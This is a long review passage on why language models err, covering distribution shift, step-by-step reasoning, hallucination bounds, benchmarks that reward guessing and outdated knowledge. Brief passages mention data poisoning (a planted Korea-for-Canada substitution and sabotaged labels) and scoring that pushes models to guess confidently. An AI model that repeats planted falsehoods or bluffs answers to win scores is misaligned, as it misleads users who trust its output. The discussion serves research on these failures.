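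Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the letter tasks. On the unseen combination, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step tasks alone, the models scored 0% and 0.26% on three-step tasks. So the collapse also occurs in pretrained models, not just in models trained only on strings of letters.

### Prompts from real users

Letter strings are very different from what people ask a chatbot. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used English prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They set up 192 cases in which the training prompts and the test prompts came from different periods, groups of users or places. The groups differed in when people first used the service and how often they wrote.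 They fine-tuned three pretrained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, which produced 81 models.

The study's main result is an average loss rate of 73%. For each case, Seegmiller and Preum trained a second model on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, and the loss rate is the share of comparisons that the second model won. It does not measure a fall in accuracy, because a model could lose 73 of the 100 comparisons by giving slightly less helpful answers, without making any factual errors.

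| What changed | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Similarity of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time period | 44% | 37% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 0.61 |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 0.05 |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1, and random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other.

Models trained on older prompts were only a little worse than their rivals, though the disadvantage tended to grow with the time gap. The results for user groups are harder to interpret, because prompts from different groups were slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high. This may be partly because the rivals in the time comparison trained on all the months up to the test, including those the older models had trained on. In the comparisons of user groups and places, the two models trained on prompts from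 separate sources.

Other differences may have helped the rivals. The training answers came from several OpenAI models, so if groups used different ones, a rival could have learned its group's usual answer style. Frequent users also tended to reuse a template with small changes, so a rival may have trained on near-copies of some test prompts. The results are good evidence that a small model benefits from fine-tuning on prompts like those it will receive, but much weaker evidence that a model with sound knowledge fails when new people use it.

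### Longer chains from short ones

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion about unfamiliar tasks. They argue that an unfamiliar task may consist entirely of familiar steps. A model that has learned to translate English into French and French into German can translate English into German by writing out the French first. They prove that

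R_task ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

Here R_task is the expected loss on the final answer, R₁ to R_T are the expected losses on the T separate steps, k is the number of tokens in each step, and B is again the largest possible loss. The multiplier does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum may grow as steps are added.

The proof starts from the first step that goes wrong. All the text before that step is correct, so the error already counts toward the model's ordinary loss on that step. If the model ranks a wrong token as the most probable, it gives the right token a probability of at most one half. The loss for that token is then at least log 2, or (log 2)/k averaged over the step's k tokens. A low loss on every step therefore limits how often the chain can go wrong. The argument requires the text written so far to contain everything the next step needs.

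To test the idea, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to apply operations to strings of six Greek letters. The five operations were reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing consecutive repeats and moving the first letter to the end. Every training example in the main comparison had three steps. Some models learned to write out each step, and others learned to give only the answer.

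| Steps in the test | Steps written out | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | 96% | 30% |
| 7 | 89% | 11% |
| 9 | 79% | 5% |

The models that wrote out their steps also kept a record of the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed much of this record in a related experiment, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85% to 68%.

The related experiment is the closest counterpart to Zhao and colleagues' unseen pairs. One operation appeared in training only by itself, never in a longer chain. The models still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step tasks, depending on which operation was trained alone.

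Writing out the steps made longer tasks possible, but each step was less reliable than in a chain of familiar length. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, 99.3% accuracy on three steps would imply about 98% on nine. Actual accuracy on nine steps was 79%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 2.5% per step instead of 0.2%.

### Shifted and corrupted mathematics training

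Liang and colleagues ran further tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned two pretrained models on 30,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions. They created a shift by choosing training problems whose topics, number of steps or size of answer were unusual for GSM8K. They introduced defects into a given share of the solutions by deleting one step or changing a number in it.

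| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 64.4% |
| Random problems, answers only | 8.2% | 19.4% |
| Random problems, with steps | 39.1% | 79.2% |
| Unusual topics | 37.5% | 78.6% |
| Unusual number of steps | 36.6% | 79.5% |
| Unusual size of answer | 38.7% | 79.1% |
| 20% of solutions corrupted | 37.6% | 77.2% |
| 50% of solutions corrupted | 37.7% | 75.7% |

None of the shifts lowered the score by more than 2.6 points. But the shifts were mild, since Liang and colleagues describe MetaMathQA and GSM8K as the same family of problems. Qwen2.5 also solved 64% of the test before any fine-tuning, so it didn't depend on the selected problems to learn arithmetic.

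Corrupting half the solutions lowered one model's score by 1.5 points and the other's by 3.5. This is consistent with the experiment in which fine-tuned models repeated a planted substitution of Korea for Canada in most of their answers. The planted examples all taught the same falsehood, whereas random deletions and wrong numbers teach nothing consistent, and each corrupted solution kept its other steps. A model that tolerates scattered mistakes may therefore still learn a mistake that the corpus repeats.

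### Why the two sets of results differ

Pretraining can't fully explain the gap between near 0% and 79%, because the pretrained models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned also collapsed. The variety of the training examples is a more likely reason. With only three pairs of operations, a model could get every training example right by memorising what usually comes next. Five operations allow up to 125 three-step chains, and that shortcut would fail on many of them, while carrying out the named operation is a simpler rule that always works.

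The written record probably helped too. After six steps of a nine-step task, it contains a string and three remaining operations, much like the start of a training example. Neither team tried the other's tasks, so it is uncertain how much each difference matters.

The distance term Δ in the bound of Zhao and colleagues has the same value for the 79% and 0.01% results. It is 1, its maximum, for a nine-step task because such a task can't occur in a corpus of three-step tasks. It is also 1 for a pair of operations that never occurred in training. The difference in results seems to depend on whether each step was familiar and whether the examples ruled out shortcuts, and Δ measures neither.

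The view that failures come from unfamiliar tasks is hard to test because almost any task resembles the training corpus in some respects and not in others. If researchers decide which respects count only after seeing the score, they can call a task familiar whenever the model succeeds and unfamiliar whenever it fails. To test the view, they need to measure how unfamiliar a task is before they run the model.

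### From small models to frontier models

When researchers train a small model from scratch, they know exactly what is in its corpus, which makes cause and effect much clearer. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that letter strings lack the richness and ambiguity of language. They also note that the training data of commercial models is not public, so outsiders can't calculate how far a given prompt is from it. A high score on a well-known test may mean only that the questions were in the training data.

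Frontier models in 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. These proofs could not have been in any training corpus because no one had written them before. It is therefore not a general rule that these models fail on new combinations of familiar steps. Liang and colleagues' account fits better, since a proof is a long chain of steps, many of them standard, and later steps can use earlier results. But their theory covers models that learn from worked examples and excludes reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model's successful attempts.

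The proofs do not refute the narrower claim that rare tasks are harder for a model than common ones. A mathematician can run a model many times and keep the attempt that passes a proof checker, so a published proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. Someone who asks a chatbot one question usually gets one answer and has no checker.

Evidence from large recent models also supports the narrower claim. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was less likely to recall a fact it had stored if the fact came from a rarely visited Wikipedia page.

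## Errors that fit neither kind, and defects that depend on use

There are two objections to dividing errors into those caused by bad data and those caused by unfamiliar tasks. First, a model can get an ordinary question wrong even if its training data is flawless, so the division leaves some errors out. Second, data is only good or bad for a particular purpose, so a data defect is itself a kind of mismatch.

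### Errors from a perfect corpus

Kalai and colleagues proved in a 2025 preprint that pretraining pushes a model toward false statements even if its corpus contains none and users' questions follow the same distribution as those in the corpus. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restated the result and added experiments on how tests reward guessing.

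The result needs a proof because some models never output false statements, such as one that always outputs "I don't know" or one that reproduces documents from an error-free corpus. But pretraining penalises both because they predict text badly.

The proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts plausible texts into valid ones and errors. If the model gives a text a probability above a certain threshold, the classifier calls it valid, and otherwise it calls it an error. Half the texts in the classifier's test come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked evenly from all the plausible ones. A model that classifies badly must also generate errors:

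err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. V is the set of plausible valid texts, E is the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are their sizes. The threshold is 1/|E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their share of the training distribution.

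Suppose the training distribution consists of the birthdays of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often, and the corpus happens to include only 800 of them. The model learns those 800. It has no information about the other 200, so it spreads each person's probability of 1 in 1,000 evenly over 365 dates, which gives each date 1 in 365,000. There are 364,000 false birthday statements, so the threshold is 1 in 364,000. Every date for those 200 people falls below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including the correct ones.

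It has rejected 20% of the valid statements and accepted no false ones. Valid statements are half the test, so err_iiv is 10%. |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.3%, and δ is zero because the model gives the 800 known birthdays a total probability of exactly 80%, which is their true share. The bound implies that at least 19.7% of the model's statements are false. The true figure is 19.9%, because the model picks one of the other 200 people a fifth of the time and then gets the date wrong in 364 cases out of 365.

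The factor of two comes from the two mistakes the classifier can make. If it accepts an error, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. If it rejects valid text, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts, taken together, the same total probability they have in real text. The valid texts among them can receive at most |V|/|E| in total, since each gets 1/|E| or less, and the rest goes to errors.

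Pretraining keeps δ small. If the texts above the threshold had too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would lower the pretraining penalty, so training would tend to make that correction.

### Facts that appear once

In practice nobody can count the birthdays missing from a corpus, so Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If you remove one example from the corpus at random, its fact is absent from the rest only if it was a singleton, so the singleton rate approximates the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has only had pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. These need not be the birthdays that appear once, since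 the model may have memorised those.

The exact statement holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here, sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million. So "at least 20%" is a rounded figure for very large corpora. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about sr.

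The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for facts a model could work out. An earlier version of the result appeared in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic bound in that paper becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough, unless one adds an assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts.

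Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), tested the relationship on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. When they gave extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, hallucination fell by half in some cases and miscalibration rose. This is consistent with the bound, which permits fewer errors when δ is larger.

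Supporters of the data view could reply that a missing birthday is a measurable gap in the corpus. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that simple statistics of the training data are enough to estimate the hallucination rate of a well-calibrated model. But there is no faulty data to remove. Adding more obituaries would supply some of the missing birthdays but also introduce new people who are mentioned only once. Adding honest "I don't know" answers wouldn't solve the problem either, because the theorem already covers corpora that contain them.

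Calling the question unfamiliar doesn't help much either. "When was she born?" is a very ordinary question, and the theorem assumes that questions in use follow the same distribution as questions in training.

### Models that cannot represent the answer

References to books and articles are a problem for the singleton account. People usually mention a publication many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other publications, so the singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

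The simplest case of a poor model is a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each. If the two prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however good its corpus.

Modern models are trained on far more text but have other weaknesses. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The software had split the word into the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model didn't receive each letter separately. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out first and reliably counted one D. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data can't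 explain the difference. They accept that the task's unfamiliarity may have contributed, but think the poor model matters more.

No model can answer every question. For example, nobody expects a chatbot to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue more broadly that no computable model can avoid errors, whatever its training data or prompts. They list all models at all stages of training, list all possible prompts, and define the correct answer to the nth prompt as something other than the nth model's output, so every model on the list gets at least one prompt wrong.

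The proof is sound, but it shows little about ordinary questions, because its correct answers are constructed specifically to contradict the models. Under its definition, "I don't know" is also a failure whenever a different answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues don't count "I don't know" as an error, and they give a simple example of a system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

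### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, though this would worsen its calibration as measured by δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage such answers. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so a guess can only help. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, only WildBench gives even partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

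On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy. It answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest.

Kalai and colleagues then added a line to each question saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini's correct answers rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%. The model's weights and the questions had not changed. It answered nearly 62% more of the questions, and fewer than one in ten of those extra answers added to its correct total.

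They also tried a basic safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. The rates of wrong answers here are derived from the scores Kalai and colleagues report.

| Model | Correct, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
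| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a guess with a 75% chance of being right gains nothing on average.

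These experiments show that instructions and scoring can change how much a model guesses. They don't show how much of the guessing in today's models came from benchmarks, because nobody trained two models that differed only in how developers scored them. But benchmarks could plausibly encourage guessing even when the training data contains no false sentences and users ask ordinary questions.

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift and "garbage in, garbage out", meaning errors copied from the data, as separate causes of error alongside missing facts, poor models and problems too hard to compute. They add that several factors may combine in one error. On their account, the division into bad data and unfamiliar tasks is valid but incomplete.

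### A corpus is stale for something

The other objection is that some data defects depend on use. A corpus that ends in 2023 is stale for someone who wants this week's news but fine for someone writing about the French Revolution. Since only the question differs, staleness looks like a runtime mismatch.

Other supposed defects also depend on how the model will be used. Abusive forum posts are harmful in the training data of a children's tutor but useful in that of a moderation tool, and Longpre and colleagues found that filtering such text made models worse at recognising it. Spelling mistakes are noise if the model is meant to write clean prose, but a corpus without them is defective if the model has to understand people who type badly.

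Official guidance also treats staleness as relative to use. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, warns that training datasets may become "stale or outdated relative to deployment context" and that data may not properly represent a system's context or intended use. On this wording, an auditor who has the corpus but doesn't know what the system is for can't tell whether the corpus is stale.

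### Where conflicting answers hide

A standard result in learning theory makes the objection sharper. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that learns in one setting, the source, and works in another, the target. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. In simplified form, their bound is

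ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the classifier, and ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are its error rates in the target and source settings. The second term on the right, ½d, measures how different the source and target inputs are. Any two classifiers of the same type as h disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any such pair. The third term, λ, is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this type can achieve. The full version adds a term for estimating d from a limited sample.

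The middle term improves on total variation distance, which Zhao and colleagues use in their bound. Ben-David and colleagues point out that, in general, nobody can estimate total variation accurately from limited samples, and that it counts differences that no classifier of the relevant type could detect. Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs, such as emails that nobody has marked as spam or not spam.

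Looking for data defects in the first term and mismatch in the second can miss an error entirely. Suppose 30% of all messages are airline offers, which the first group marks as spam and the new user wants to read. Both receive the same messages in the same proportions, so d is zero. The filter has learned the first group's preferences perfectly, so its source error is also zero, but it is wrong about 30% of the new user's mail. The whole error is in λ, which is 0.3 because any filter must get each airline offer wrong for either the first group or the new user.

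Now suppose that the group and the new user agree about airline offers, but a saboteur has switched the labels on those messages in the training data. The filter learns the switched labels perfectly. Source error is again zero, because the bound measures it against the training labels, whether or not those labels are correct. The divergence is zero and λ is 0.3. All three terms are the same for this sabotaged corpus as for an honest one whose authors wanted something different from what the new user wants.

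An outdated answer is a similar case. People may ask which team Lionel Messi plays for as often after a transfer as before, so the inputs stay the same, but the conflict between the old and new answers raises λ. A poor model also raises λ, since even the best available classifier may do badly in both settings. Unlabelled inputs can't reveal either problem, so someone has to find the correct answers in the target setting.

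The bound is for binary classifiers, so it applies to language models only by analogy. It is also an upper limit, so a large λ removes the guarantee of low error but doesn't prove that error will be high. Even so, the bound is a serious problem for anyone trying to separate bad data from mismatch by measuring distributions alone.

### What lies outside the web

Mismatch is similarly difficult to define. Researchers used to call an input out-of-distribution if nothing like it was in the training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on broad, varied web text has made this boundary less clear. If a corpus includes legal codes, chat logs, recipes and misspelled forum posts, it is hard to name a prompt that is unlike all of it.

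Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the difficulty by training a small model only on simple, cleanly spelled stories, so that any typo was new to it. They examined it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are usually active. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more features were active than with clean text. The mismatch view requires a measure of unfamiliarity that doesn't depend on whether the model answers correctly, and the number of active features could provide one. But counting them requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

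They also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When 5% of the words in the questions had typos, GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 66.7% to 51.0%. The web is full of typos, so they can't be new to these models. Perhaps exam questions with typos are rarer, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check. The drop in accuracy also isn't proportional to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini lost 7 points at 5% and only 6 more when the rate rose to 75%.

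Broad training can also hide a mismatch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, notes that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goal, the form of interaction or an unstated assumption changes. Anyone judging whether a prompt is unfamiliar therefore has to choose in which respect to compare it with the training data.

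### Faults for every legitimate use

Defenders of the distinction can reply that some text is bad whatever the model is for. If someone changes a worked solution so that 7 × 8 comes out as 54, no student, engineer or historian is better off with a model that learned from it. The same is true of the planted substitution of Korea for Canada. The NIST list also allows for such cases, since it includes "intentional or unintentional changes during training" as a separate risk, without mentioning the context of use.

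Some uses of false or poisoned data are only apparent exceptions. A tool for spotting false claims needs to train on false claims, but they must be labeled as false. Unlabeled text that presents a falsehood as true would mislead that tool as well. A security researcher may want a poisoned corpus to study, but has no use for a model that gives customers wrong answers.

The notation of Kalai and colleagues, in which V is the set of valid statements and E the set of errors, suggests a way to separate defects that depend on use from those that don't. "Edison invented the light bulb" belongs in E whenever it is read. "Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain" was in V when journalists wrote it and moved to E when he left. A statement that was false when written is a defect for every honest use, while one that became false later is a defect only for uses after the change. If the corpus attached a date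 to the second kind of statement, it would serve both historical and current uses.

This reply works for corrupted and planted text, but not for staleness or thin coverage. Defining a data defect as a fault that exists regardless of what anyone later asks is too strict for these two, because they count as defects only once someone specifies a period or a group of users the model is supposed to serve.

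### Which change would have prevented the error?

Despite both objections, we can still ask the practical question of which change would have prevented an error. Deleting the planted text would have prevented the planted substitution. If a model gets an exam question wrong only when the question contains a typo, correcting the spelling is enough. Preventing the miscounted Ds seems to require a different model, since DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly where DeepSeek-V3 had failed.

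An error can often be prevented in more than one way. A newer corpus would have corrected an outdated claim about Messi, and so would a recent news story in the prompt. When the corpus lacks a person's birthday, the remedy depends on whether we want to prevent one error or many. Adding an obituary would prevent only the error about that person, whereas a penalty for wrong guesses could reduce errors about everyone the corpus leaves out.

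A successful repair also doesn't prove where the fault began. Adding one line to the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 21% to 77%, and deleting that line would prevent most of them. This wouldn't show that the questions were unfamiliar, because they were the same both times and the line changed the penalty for a wrong answer. To test whether unfamiliar wording is responsible, a tester has to change the wording and keep the incentive to guess the same.

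## Outdated answers

When a language model names a former office-holder as the current one, there are three possible causes, and each calls for a different repair. The model may never have learned the newer fact. It may have learned both facts but still give the older one a higher probability. Or it may be able to give the current answer but repeat an old document in the prompt instead.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) give two examples from Llama 2 7B, whose training data they take to end in September 2022. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf. Josh Shapiro had replaced Wolf in January 2023, too late for the training data to include the change. When asked who owned the computer company Dynabook in 2020, the model named Toshiba. The right answer was Sharp, which had taken ownership well before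 September 2022, so the training data may have included that change. The wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had failed to learn of Sharp's ownership or had learned of it and still favoured Toshiba.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this stated cutoff from the effective cutoff for a particular source, which is the date of the version of that source that the model matches best. In the paper's example, someone asks a model with a stated cutoff of 2023 for tax advice and gets the 2022 rules.

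To measure effective cutoffs, the team collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and calculated each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average pretraining penalty per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions have the lowest average perplexity.

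Models trained on the Pile best matched the March 2020 version of Wikipedia, which the Pile's builders had included and deliberately repeated three times. The RedPajama models best matched versions from mid-2019, even though their corpus contained a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the corpus and found that more than 80% of its Wikipedia documents predated 2023.

The old versions came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in many corpora. A crawl from 2023 contains Wikipedia text from as early as 2016, partly because other websites copy articles and never update them. Adding a newer crawl therefore adds old text along with the new. Deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly, for example in spacing or citation numbers. An article's old versions can then appear many times in the corpus while the newest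 appears once, so the model trains on the old ones more often.

A comparison of two sets of Pythia models supports this explanation. One set trained on the original Pile, which included the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and the other trained on a deduplicated version. The second set had an earlier effective cutoff. So deduplication can make a model more outdated if it removes deliberate copies of the newest text but misses accidental copies of older text.

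### Why one date is not enough

An effective cutoff of 2019 means that the model predicts the wording of the 2019 articles best, though it may still have learned facts about 2020. The RedPajama corpus contained the 2023 articles, so a model could have learned facts from them while still predicting the older wording better.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) applied the Wikipedia method to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its training data runs to December 2023, but the method gave an effective cutoff of May 2019. They also gave the model phrases such as "In 2021 there" and checked whether it favoured a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The first year for which it no longer favours the past tense is its implicit current year, which was 2022 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across 13 base models, this method's estimates differed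 from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method.

For users, the more useful measure is whether a model can answer questions about a given month. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that became public between January 2023 and September 2026. They fitted a curve to each model's monthly accuracy that starts at a constant high level, declines in a straight line, and then stays at a low level. The last column shows the first month at each model's low level.

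| Model | Stated cutoff | Decline complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

None of these models reached the low level before its stated cutoff month, but the decline can be slow. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before it reached the low level. The month it reached that level also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy. August is later than the stated cutoff, perhaps because some of the news had reached specialists earlier or could be guessed.

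Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge up to February 2025 and that its training data ends in July 2025. The gap makes sense because people keep writing about an event for years, and a corpus that ends soon after the event has little of that text. The measured date agrees with the February date, but it is imprecise. When the team resampled the questions, most results fell between July 2024 and April 2025.

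A model's stated cutoff can differ substantially from its measured one. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021, so asking a model is an unreliable way to find its cutoff.

If the training data lacks the newer fact, rewording the question can at best produce a lucky guess. The model needs either further training on newer text or retrieval. Fine-tuning alone may not be enough, since it did not remove the performance loss caused by old pretraining text when Longpre and colleagues retrained models under controlled conditions.

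### When the model has both facts

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model has learned the newer fact but favours the older one. They used Wikidata, a public database, to collect 8,746 changes of head of state or government, chief executive, chairperson or sports coach between 2010 and 2024. They tested four base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

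For each change, they compared the probabilities of the two names after a plain question ("Who is the …?") and after one with a date from the newer holder's term ("As of 2021, who was the …?"). They called a case a conflict if the older name was more probable after the plain question and the newer name was more probable after the dated one.

They also needed to exclude cases in which the model barely knew the newer name. Their filter kept a change only if the newer name had an average log-probability of at least −3 per token after the dated question. That is a probability of about 5% per token, so passing the filter is modest evidence that the model knew the name.

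The researchers then put a short date in front of the plain question to see how many conflicts this would correct. The last column is derived from their figures.

| Model | Conflicts | Conflicts as share of changes that passed the filter | Share of conflicts corrected by a date | Corrected cases as share of all 8,746 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 101 | 4.1% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 248 | 7.1% | 78% | 2.2% |
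| Mistral 7B | 481 | 8.5% | 79% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 596 | 10.3% | 81% | 5.5% |

The percentages have different denominators, and the 81% is a share of the conflicts only. With Llama 3.1 8B, about 5,780 of the 8,746 changes passed the filter, and 596 of those were conflicts. Adding a date corrected about 480 of these conflicts. The model favoured the older name for more than half of all the changes, or roughly 4,700, so the date is known to have corrected only about a tenth of the model's outdated preferences.

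This doesn't prove that the newer fact was missing in the other nine-tenths. The researchers tried the short date only on the conflicts, and it might have helped elsewhere. A model that knows neither name will also favour the older one about half the time. The overall rates, 53% to 54%, are close to that, so many of these preferences may be little better than chance.

The recovery rates are also high partly because a case counts as a conflict only if a dated question has already reversed the preference. Still, the date doesn't contain the new office-holder's name, so the model must have learned the name in training. A specific date seems to work much better than an undated instruction to give the most up-to-date fact, which corrected only 15% to 42% of the conflicts.

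Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to two supplied names, which is an easier test than having the models produce the right name. When the models wrote freely, they often produced definitions or other irrelevant text, and neither a date nor any other intervention reliably brought out the newer name. Base models are bad at answering questions, so this may be weak evidence about chatbots. Still, the recovery rates measure a shift in probabilities, not answers that a user would see.

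### Setting a model to a date

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured written answers in *Set the Clock*, a study of temporal alignment, which means getting a model to answer as of a chosen date. They collected 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B had training data up to September 2022, but its answers agreed best with the facts of 2019.

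The team scored answers by F1, which measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct one. Llama 2 70B scored 17.2 out of 100 when judged against the facts of 2022. Adding the year and five worked examples to the prompt raised the score to 27.4. After fine-tuning on other questions with their 2022 answers, the model scored 27.9 without a year in the prompt.

The fine-tuning apparently led the model to use some 2022 answers it had already learned in pretraining, rather than simply teaching it new facts. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and the improvement was no greater for test questions that resembled training ones. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years did not move the model towards recent facts. A score of 27.9 is still low, however, and many of the remaining errors were probably due to missing knowledge.

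Stating the date in a prompt has limited effect even when the model has learned the fact. van Adrichem and colleagues told models what year it was and asked them to name the current year. The models gave the stated year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but their choice of verb tense, an implicit measure, matched it only 1.7% of the time. A model can therefore report the current year correctly while many of its associations still reflect the period of its training data.

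Models also connect facts with dates unreliably. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models on 2,003 past facts. For example, they checked whether a model gave "Barack Obama" a higher probability as US president after "In 2011" than after "In 1998". The five best models favoured the right date in 72% to 83% of comparisons. The most consistent model got every comparison right for only 6% of the facts, though this is a hard standard to meet because each fact had on average about 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones. Still, errors in roughly a fifth of comparisons are a problem for any repair that relies on dates.

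### Old documents in the prompt

Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks, but the document it fetches may be out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested what happens when a model already has the right answer but is given an outdated document. The advice in each document was once correct, and despite the paper's title, nobody planted the documents to mislead. The researchers gathered 317 reversals of guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. A typical reversal in law is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a doctrine under which courts had deferred to government agencies for four decades.

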